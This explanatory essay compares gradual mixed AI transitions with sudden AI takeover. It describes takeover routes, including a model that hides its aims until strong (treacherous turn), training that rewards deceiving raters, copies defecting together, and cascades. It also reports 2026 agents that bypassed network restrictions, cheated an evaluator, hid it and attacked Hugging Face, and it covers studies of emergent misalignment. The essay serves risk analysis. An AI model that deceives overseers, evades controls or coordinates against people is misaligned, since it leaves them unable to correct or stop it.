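# Gradual, mixed AI transition or sudden AI takeover: which is more dangerous?

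## What are the two scenarios, and what would make one more dangerous?

Some researchers fear that people will lose control of artificial intelligence (AI), and two scenarios recur in their work. In one, a single AI system or a coordinated group of systems seizes power in one short event. In the other, companies and governments deploy more and more AI systems over a period of years. Some of those systems do what people want and some don't, and people lose control so gradually that nobody could later name the day it happened. The two scenarios call for different preparations, so it matters which is more dangerous and what "dangerous" means here.

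An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else. Alignment is a matter of degree. A coding assistant that occasionally fakes a test result is mildly misaligned, while one that would disable its operators to keep running is severely misaligned. A *takeover* has happened when AI systems whose goals people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions. It can be slow and nonviolent. In a *sudden takeover*, a single system or coordinated group of systems takes control in one short event. A *mixed transition* is a period of years in which aligned and misaligned systems are both in use and both grow in number and capability.

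A *copy* is one running instance of a model. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model, and any flaw in the model is present in all of them. *Homogeneity of alignment* is the degree to which the AI systems in use at one time are equally aligned or misaligned. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. Even separately developed models may share weaknesses. A population of a million copies may therefore be much less mixed than one would expect from its size.

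### Takeoff and takeover

Takeoff and takeover can each be slow or fast. *Takeoff* is the growth of AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it, and *takeover* is a change in who makes the decisions. A gradual takeoff can still end in a sudden takeover. Suppose AI systems improve steadily for ten years, and at each step banks, armies and power companies hand a little more work to them. At the end of the decade, a coordinated group of those systems might be able to take control in a weekend. The steady growth would not have slowed the takeover, and it may have made it possible, since the systems were already in place by then.

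The opposite combination is also coherent. AI capability might rise sharply within months while people stay in charge for a while, but depend on AI more each year until they can't switch it off without serious harm.

A slow takeoff leaves more time for a *warning shot*, a harmful but survivable event that shows people a danger they could still avert. It probably also makes it harder for any one project to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. How much harder is very uncertain, because nobody knows how large that lead would have to be.

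### Seven takeover scenarios

Researchers have turned these ideas into concrete stories. Three variables distinguish the seven prominent ones: whether AI capability jumps or grows step by step, whether one AI system or project ends up holding power (a *unipolar* outcome) or many share it (a *multipolar* one), and what kind of misalignment causes the harm.

Misalignment here comes in two kinds. In *outer* misalignment, the training objective itself is wrong. For example, developers reward a system for lowering reported crime, and it learns to suppress the reports. In *inner* misalignment, the system picks up some other goal during training, such as a general drive to gain influence, because pursuing that goal happened to help it score well.

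| Scenario | Takeoff | Who ends up in charge | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box: one system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Fast | One system | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy: several systems leap ahead within months and divide up production | Fast | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1: systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and human influence fades | Slow | Many | Outer |
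| Another (outer) alignment failure story: systems make the world look good to their overseers | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production web: systems maximise output, whatever it costs people | Slow | Many | Outer, with a cruder objective |
| What failure looks like, part 2: influence-seeking systems behave well until a crisis | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage: one system pulls ahead of its rivals | Slow | One system | Outer or inner |

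Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the brain in a box famous. Andrew Critch wrote the flash economy and production web stories, and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the soft-takeoff story. The other three come from Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now also warns of something quicker. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that a large group of AI models, acting together beyond human control, might try to bring down a government.

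Five of the seven scenarios have a slow takeoff. The table has no column for the speed of the takeover itself, which would group the scenarios differently. Kokotajlo's scenario, like the brain in a box, ends with one system defeating all opposition, but in a world that AI has already changed a great deal. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a rapid chain of failures, and people can't get rid of the systems afterwards. Part 1 describes the most gradual takeover, with no discrete point at which the process becomes irreversible.

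Aligned systems are missing from the table too. All seven stories are about how misaligned systems prevail, and the three variables don't cover how similar the systems are to one another or whether they cooperate or fight. The table has no row for a world in which a bank's fraud checker works as intended but its trading agent doesn't. Kokotajlo's story comes closest, since its systems are misaligned to varying degrees. The classification is therefore a good guide to how a takeover might end, but it doesn't help much in predicting how a mixed population of systems would behave before then.

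### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, divides the subject differently, by how the causes add up. An *existential risk* is the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She argues that most writing about such risks from AI assumes the decisive hypothesis, that an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event". Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that a series of smaller disruptions weakens society over time, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

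Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another, to explain how small disruptions could add up. She describes four steps. The first is an initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads through connections, as when a small trading error sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets. Next it grows, through either an error cascade, in which other systems build on a faulty output and magnify the fault, or a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Kasirzadeh's political example of a feedback loop is a government that increases AI surveillance, meets resistance from citizens and responds with more surveillance. Finally, the whole system reaches a threshold at which even a small push can change it abruptly.

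Each disruption also reduces society's capacity to absorb the next one. The argument depends mostly on this step, because without it people could recover from each disruption separately. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries on the way to collapse, and people living through one could easily mistake it for the end of the trouble.

Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have degraded public debate, and household devices give criminals a way into critical networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets already unstable from manipulation crash during the blackout. Riots follow, and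 years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments, busy with their own emergencies, fail to respond jointly, and regional conflicts widen into wars.

On the decisive path, a misaligned superintelligence is the only source of disturbance, and it can reach every important part of the economy and infrastructure at once. More computing power makes it more capable, which lets it gain more computing power, and each round leaves people less room to intervene. On the accumulative path, the disturbances come from many AI systems that each affect only a cluster of institutions, and the danger arises where those clusters connect.

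Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and rebuilt. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, citing how quickly COVID-19 went from a regional outbreak to a global emergency. That is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, which is what makes a risk existential, since the world got through the pandemic. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She treats this complexity as an advantage because it directs attention to thresholds and early signals that people could monitor. But she grants that such monitoring needs significant development and that researchers still have to test the hypothesis with simulations, so for now she has only a plausible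 mechanism and an illustration.

The accumulative path differs from the mixed transition in two ways. First, people cause much of the harm in the MISTER story. Criminals break into devices, private laboratories make pathogens, and governments spy on citizens. Perfectly obedient AI tools would be enough for most of this. Second, the accumulative path ends in collapse, while a mixed transition might end with a society that still functions but that people no longer run.

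### What counts as losing control

Official bodies tend to write about *loss of control*, but they define it differently. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The 2025 edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The newer wording separates losses that people could reverse with great sacrifice from losses that they couldn't reverse. Only the irreversible losses are past the *point of no return*, the moment after which people can no longer regain control, whether or not they notice it.

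The UN's definition is broader. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts control as lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts, who released this first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a similar definition, based on people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

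The two definitions may classify the same incident differently. The UN brief covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity problems between May and July 2026. According to the panel's page on *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. While it lasted, the episode plausibly met the UN definition, which has no clause about regaining control. It probably doesn't meet the Safety Report's, because people did stop the activity. The panel treats the episode as a warning about one possible route to losing control, and doesn't estimate how likely or how near a severe case is.

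None of these definitions specifies a speed, so in principle a slow loss of control qualifies as readily as a fast one. Earlier writers mostly assumed that a capable system was either under human control or not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, which can build up through drift, dependency and the displacement of people from the systems that govern collective life. Researchers call the fullest version of this *gradual disempowerment*, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that enough disruption would be sufficient for people to lose control, even if no AI gained it.

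The UN wording describes a single autonomous system that nobody can stop, so it fits such cases badly. If every company could switch off each of its AI systems, but no country could survive switching them all off, no individual system would match the UN description. People would still have lost something that most of them would call control.

### Four meanings of "more dangerous"

Calling one scenario more dangerous can mean that it is more likely to occur, that it is more likely to end in catastrophe once it has occurred, that its outcome would be worse, or that it would be harder to stop. The word "risk" is similarly ambiguous, and Kasirzadeh lists four established uses of it: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still rank the scenarios differently because they use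 the word differently.

Some simple arithmetic keeps the meanings apart:

chance of catastrophe by a given route = chance that the route occurs × chance of catastrophe if it occurs

Multiplying the result by how bad the catastrophe would be gives an expected loss, the last of the uses on Kasirzadeh's list.

The two factors on the right can rank the scenarios in opposite orders. A mixed transition only requires companies to keep deploying systems of uneven reliability, and no system has to outwit everybody. It also leaves years for repairs, so a good share of such transitions might end well. A sudden takeover requires much more, including a misaligned goal, enough capability to beat all opposition, and an opening. Once it's complete, there is hardly any way to recover. On this reasoning, the mixed transition is more likely to occur and the sudden takeover is more likely to be catastrophic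 if it occurs, but this doesn't settle which contributes more to the overall risk of catastrophe.

Part of that contrast comes from the definitions. A sudden takeover has succeeded by definition, since a failed attempt would be classed as a warning shot, whereas a mixed transition is a period that could end in many ways. Counting attempted takeovers instead of completed ones would narrow the gap. The categories also overlap. A mixed transition can end in a sudden takeover, so anyone who estimates the two separately and adds the results counts that outcome twice.

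The severity of the outcome is separate from its speed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that an irreversible loss of control, though existential, need not kill everyone and could instead mean a permanent dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity. Whether extinction or marginalisation follows depends on the goals of the systems in charge and what those systems need people for. A slow transition could produce systems just as indifferent to human survival as a sudden one could.

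A sudden takeover would present a clear target but leave very little time to stop it, while a mixed transition would leave more time but present a less clear target. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of sector regulators who share data for accumulative risks, much as financial supervisors watch for trouble building up across banks. The chance that a scenario ends in catastrophe once it has begun already includes how hard it is to stop, so adding that difficulty to the total as a further penalty would count it twice. Considering the difficulty separately is still useful for deciding which scenario's odds an extra year of work or an extra regulator would lower most, and that scenario may not be the most likely or the most deadly.

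## How could a sudden takeover happen, and can a gradual transition end in one?

Whether more time or regulation would prevent a sudden takeover depends on how the takeover would happen. Researchers have described four main routes. One requires AI capability to rise sharply in a world much like today's. The other three begin after AI has been spreading for years, so any of them could be the last stage of a gradual transition.

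### One system races ahead and hides its aims

The oldest proposed route to a sudden takeover is *recursive self-improvement*. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes him and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the route's name. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* added a reason people might not see the danger coming. In a *treacherous turn*, a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak, because its operators would otherwise retrain it or shut it down, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour while a system is weak is therefore poor evidence of good aims, since aligned and misaligned systems would both show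 it.

Cotra illustrates this with a story in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a huge variety of tasks and rewards it according to human ratings and other scores. Alex becomes a creative planner and learns a lot about its situation, including how its training works and what its raters are like. The raters make mistakes, so Alex can sometimes score higher by telling them what they want to hear than by doing what they asked. Training therefore favours a model that looks safe whenever anyone checks but cheats where nobody will notice.

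In the laboratory this does little harm. Then Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on scientific research, and technology changes faster than the staff can follow. At some point Alex can get more by seizing control than by pleasing people, almost whatever it ultimately wants. If it wants reward, control lets it set its own reward forever, and if it wants something else, control gives it the security and resources to pursue that. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Cotra thinks the penalty would probably teach Alex to be more patient.

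She argues that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this style of training keeps working as models grow, and companies take only basic precautions. She finds the training assumption plausible but makes the other two only to see what would follow. She mainly expects slower progress than in this scenario, with more specialised models and years of learning on the job. Her argument is therefore a good reason to take more than basic precautions, but it isn't a forecast that a takeover will happen.

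Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine able to do all AI research might still not set off an explosion, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even superhuman systems would have to wait for experiments and for supply chains that don't exist yet. The group, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, still takes the danger seriously.

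One objection to a sudden takeover is that developers will probably catch a model in training, and not release it, if it starts deceiving them before it can do so well. A reply in the discussion of Evan Hubinger's essay *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* is that taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed are separate skills. If a model becomes good at deception and judgement early, its first takeover attempt is likely to succeed, even if all three skills improve gradually. For example, suppose a model's chance of success rises from 1% to 95% over five years. If it can hide its aims and estimate that chance correctly throughout, its operators will see no failed attempts during those years to warn them before it takes over.

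That answer depends on a system passing up every smaller gain along the way. Another participant describes an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Such a trick could succeed long before an AI could take over the world, and the victim would notice.

### One project pulls ahead during a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo describes how a takeover could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He imagines a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with several projects improving at once. He argues that since industrialisation, a 30-year technological lead over the rest of the world would probably have been enough to conquer it. His example is naval history, in which iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three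 years, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

Suppose the front-runner is four months ahead, and AI research then speeds up tenfold everywhere. If the rival still needs four months to catch up, the gap now contains 40 months of progress at the old pace, and the rival's best system is in effect more than three years out of date. But if leaks, spies, published papers and departing staff also spread ideas ten times faster, the gap shrinks to about 12 days. That is still equal to four months of progress at the old pace, so the speed-up has not increased the front-runner's technical lead.

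By Kokotajlo's yardstick, a lead is decisive when it equals about 30 years of progress at the old pace. If progress becomes ten times faster, a four-month lead equals only 40 months at the old pace, and the front-runner would need a three-year lead instead. A four-month lead would be decisive only if progress became about 90 times faster.

Kokotajlo later found a bigger mistake in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), he says he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the front-runner has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 50 a year, it is two years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 500 a year, the same 100 ideas keep it ahead for about ten weeks. It would need 1,000 to stay two years ahead.

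He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This happens when every project relies on its own discoveries, and the four-month example works in this case. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time gap shrinks dramatically.

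The route depends mostly on how much of the leader's progress is its own. Kokotajlo guesses, without giving a calculation, that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Hoarding is also expensive, since a project that sells nothing may lose out to rivals that sell products. But a known leader attracts talent and investment, collects more data from its users and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Spying and gossip may speed up less than AI research does, because they depend on people. Kokotajlo thinks this probably makes a decisive lead more likely than in past technological revolutions, but he doesn't know whether it outweighs the automatic shrinking of the lead.

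Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and easily win a war, but not that a corporation could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a corporation that gains control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, after its own AI systems have gained control of the company, rather than one that goes to war with the United States. This would take a much smaller share of the world's resources than a war. It also makes the 30-year yardstick nearly useless, because nobody knows how large a lead in persuasion the company would need.

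### Many copies defect together

Hubinger's essay mainly describes a takeover in which no individual system has to be strong. Training a frontier model costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. If the model has a hidden aim, its copies may well share it. Each copy holds only a little power, perhaps over one firm's accounts or one network's security, but if they all turned against people at once, people would lose all of those functions.

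Shared aims also remove a reason to attempt a takeover early. Suppose a lone misaligned system has a 5% chance of succeeding today, and its developer plans to replace it next month with a model that has a different aim. The system might as well try now, and it will probably fail in public. If the replacement will share its aim, the system loses nothing by waiting, so systems with the same aim can hold off until their chances are good.

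Hubinger's critics in the discussion doubted several of these steps. One noted that humans are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. This critic argued that even perfect copies could come into conflict if each wanted resources for itself, since "itself" would refer to a different system for each copy. The critic also didn't see why misaligned systems should all have acquired the same wrong goal. Hubinger answered that he expects AI systems to be much more alike than people are. Another objection was that the copies' combined ability to carry out a coordinated strike should also grow gradually, which would lead to clumsy failures first. The three-skills argument applies here too, with the same weakness about smaller gains.

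The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the nearest thing to a real case of a sudden AI takeover. OpenAI had meant roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but according to Chan and colleagues they coordinated over a makeshift message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of them joined the attack, which means that hundreds did not.

Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) collects the arguments that followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied that the OpenAI agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne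 called the episode negligence. If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, the attack is weak evidence of hidden aims. It still shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. Route three requires both that ability and hidden aims.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the more practical objection that the best models need massive data centres, so they have very few places to escape to. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, thinks a system could get round this by renting computing power from a cloud provider. Thickstun's objection seems strong against a model that copies itself across the internet, but is much weaker against copies that already run with permission in their developer's data centres, because they wouldn't have to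 escape.

### A shock sets off a chain of failures

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes how ordinary AI development could end in a sudden takeover. Developers try out enormous numbers of behaviours in training and keep those that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake, a form of inner misalignment, and do their jobs well because that earns them more responsibility. Testing for niceness doesn't solve the problem, because seeming nice then becomes the best way to gain influence. Once the systems can outthink human inspectors, people have to automate the inspection, but the automated inspectors are subject to the same pressures.

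Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for hope, he says, is that training changes a model in small steps, so it might instil roughly the right goal before the model is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But he finds it very plausible that such systems would appear by default.

For years, AI systems would mostly be useful, running services, giving sensible advice and earning money for their owners. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, says such a world would be hard to understand because very many systems would think fast and know their own fields better than anyone. Scandals would happen occasionally, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. Meanwhile, people would become less able to manage without AI systems.

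Eventually society would be unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, because their goal would be to control as much as possible after a collapse. A shock would cause a few systems to misbehave. This would put other systems in situations their training never covered, so they would fail too, and frightened people would make things worse.

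Kasirzadeh's accumulative path also ends in a cascade, but hers could happen even if every AI system obeyed its operators. In Christiano's version, some of the systems benefit from the collapse and resist repair. Gulf News reports that in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices around the world. That is good evidence that failures at a few shared suppliers can disrupt many services at once. But technicians repaired the computers afterwards, and the software did not resist.

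Influence-seeking AI systems also need power stations and chip factories. If they let the economy collapse before robots can maintain it, they may fail too. A takeover by this route is still possible, but this dependence suggests that it would either come later than the stage at which people merely depend on AI, or be a more controlled seizure of power than "cascade" implies.

Kokotajlo reads it in the second way and considers "correlated automation failure", Christiano's term for the collapse, a euphemism. In the discussion of his review, he describes AI systems that judge the moment right and jointly overthrow the old order, which he calls a coup or revolution. A reader of Christiano's essay similarly complains that its mild wording hides the military side, because every serious army would be robotic by then. On this reading, the route closely resembles simultaneous defection by copies,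 with a crisis as the signal. People might be unable to tell an accident from a revolt in the first hours. Christiano says the immediate consequences may look much like any other breakdown of a complex system.

### Is AI progress already speeding itself up?

A very fast takeoff is essential to the first route and would make the others easier, so the current pace of AI progress matters. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update gives about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the index doesn't show a second acceleration.

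Figures from inside AI companies are more dramatic. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development (R&D) work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, and are much weaker evidence of how fast the work gets done. An engineer whose assistant writes 80% of the code may spend the day checking it. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

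To get from these figures to an explosion, AI has to improve AI research by enough to outrun diminishing returns. Economists measure this with the *return to research effort*, written *r*, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort behind it:

r = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort

If research effort has to grow by 10% a year to keep software efficiency growing at 15%, then r is 1.5. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means more researchers on the same computers, so a 15% gain in efficiency supplies about 15% more effort. That is more than the 10% needed to hold the pace, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each gain in efficiency supplies too little new effort to hold the pace, and progress slows.

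Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, research would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. Those are big assumptions. The estimates also rest on limited data, and Chan and colleagues stress that they are uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the work. They calculate that it would be, without more staff or computing power, if each extra point on Epoch's index raised the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents came into use is 9%, and the effect appears to be rising. This is consistent with the values of r, which apply to full automation, because the 9% applies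 to today's partial automation. Chan and colleagues also think that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

I wouldn't lean hard on the gap between 9 and 15, though.

The inputs are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of how fast efficiency improves across the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The higher estimate implies an exponential growth rate nearly twice that of the lower one, and an error of that size could close the gap or greatly widen it.

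Several things could also stall the loop after it starts. Chan and colleagues note that if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, regardless of how capable the researchers are. And AI may help with only some parts of the work, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by just under half and then stops falling.

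Some forecasters expect AI to cross the threshold soon. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, called its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The measurements support rapid progress and a strengthening loop, but they don't establish whether the loop will become self-sustaining.

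### How gradual and sudden fit together

Progress can be gradual and still be too fast to handle. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the next but nobody would want to ski down. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Even without a sudden jump in any month, a law that took two years to pass would take effect in a very different economy.

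A sudden takeover rules out a mixed transition only if it happens before AI systems are widely used. Christiano says that a faster takeoff makes broad deployment less likely, and that the same basic problems would then play out inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. An intermediate case is the *narrow* acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI while its usefulness in the wider economy grows at the normal rate. The public could then be living through a gradual transition while one company's unreleased systems improved much faster.

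On the other three routes, a gradual transition creates the conditions for the sudden event. The slower pace helps only if people use the time to remove those conditions. A front-runner's lead matters less if ideas spread quickly. Copies can't all defect if the systems in use have different aims, and a cascade is survivable if hospitals and power grids can still run without AI.

Some gradual transitions would never involve a sudden event. In a bloodless variant of Christiano's story, military leaders issue an order one day and find that it is ignored. They panic and try to respond, but they have to act through the same automated institutions. They discover the loss of control suddenly, though it had been happening for years. Since AI is already widely used and the research loop still seems to be below its threshold, a sudden takeover currently looks more plausible as the result of a gradual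 transition than without one.

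## Can aligned and misaligned AI systems exist side by side?

A mixed transition requires aligned and misaligned AI systems to exist at the same time, and Hubinger argued in 2020 that they probably won't. He expected the AI systems in use at any one time to be about equally aligned, so people would face either mostly trustworthy systems or mostly untrustworthy ones. If he is right, no aligned systems would be available to help against the misaligned ones, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on how well developers aligned the first advanced system, even if AI progress were slow.

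### Why the systems might all be alike

The first two of Hubinger's five reasons are economic. Running copies of a system is much cheaper than training a new one, so a developer will adapt copies to new jobs instead of training a system for each. Most other organisations will find it far cheaper to buy access than to build a rival.

Some will build one anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign model. Hubinger expects them to imitate whatever has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Each generation of systems will help to build the next. Developers may modify the old system or start afresh with mostly the same methods, so he expects the new system's alignment to be similar. Eventually training will become cheap enough for small, reckless groups. By then the leading systems will be far ahead, and Hubinger thinks these groups' systems will be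 too weak to pose an existential risk.

One participant in the discussion of his essay pointed out that the Messerschmitt 109, the Spitfire and the Zero, Second World War fighters from rival countries, were all metal-skinned monoplanes with powerful propeller engines. Another replied that the degree of similarity depends on what is compared, since fighter planes are alike but vehicles in general are not. A bigger problem with the analogy is that these very similar aircraft fought on opposite sides. Two AI systems could likewise have nearly the same design but serve very different purposes.

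Some statistical research also suggests that AI systems may be uniform in their alignment. Beyond a certain size, separately trained neural networks tend to disagree less in their predictions as they grow. But models that make the same predictions may still have different aims, and it's unclear how little two models would have to disagree to count as equally aligned.

### Same algorithms, different fine-tuning

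Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that AI systems will probably share their algorithms, but not that they would therefore be equally aligned. He expected a system's alignment to depend significantly on *fine-tuning*, in which developers adapt a general model to a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A bank and a hospital would use very different examples.

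Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do every job people need, fine-tuning only tells it which job to do. In his view, such a system is either really trying to do the jobs people give it or pursuing something else, and fine-tuning it for a different job wouldn't change that. Shah asked whether this applied to GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. Hubinger indicated that he meant systems with a fairly coherent goal of their own, and said he felt pretty uncertain.

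So they disagree mostly about what a trained model is like inside. If it has one settled goal, fine-tuning it for a task will probably leave that goal unchanged. If it is closer to a bundle of habits that different situations bring out, fine-tuning could easily strengthen the wrong ones.

Shah also expected AI systems to end up about equally aligned, but for a different reason. He thought people would put in the effort to make them so, and that a mix of aligned and misaligned systems would result where people didn't.

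### A little bad data can change a model broadly

Since 2025, researchers have studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it misbehave on many unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues first showed this by training models on material such as insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. Fine-tuning it on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

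*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links misalignment after narrow fine-tuning to a small set of patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Evaluators judged 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers misaligned. When the researchers blocked those patterns throughout fine-tuning, the share fell to zero, whereas blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the patterns to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad data, also made it broadly misaligned. This suggests that the model could already misbehave in these ways and that fine-tuning made it more likely to.

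Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning depends on the original model as well as the new data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They could use the model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it appears across model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods, including very small modifications, although nobody has settled why it spreads so widely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misaligned models, but its results depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a model almost immediately, but the researchers later found that differences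 in response length explained most of the improvement. Once they had evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again.

If the sceptics are right, these studies are partly measuring surface habits, which are less worrying than changed aims. But two copies of one model can behave very differently after a small amount of extra training, and that difference is enough to create a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems.

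These results count against Hubinger's reply, though they don't refute it. The experimenters deliberately chose harmful data, which is much less innocent than a company teaching a model its filing system. Hubinger's claim was also about systems with coherent goals, which today's models may not have. Shah's argument seems stronger for the models that exist now. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that different fine-tuned models go wrong in qualitatively different ways, which would make it harder for the misaligned ones to turn against people all at once.

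### Unequal care and modified models

Another participant asked Hubinger whether a second developer might skimp on alignment if the first developer's spending on it had not improved everyday performance. Hubinger answered that anyone building an AI system will want it aligned, and that copying the method already in use will be the easiest and safest choice.

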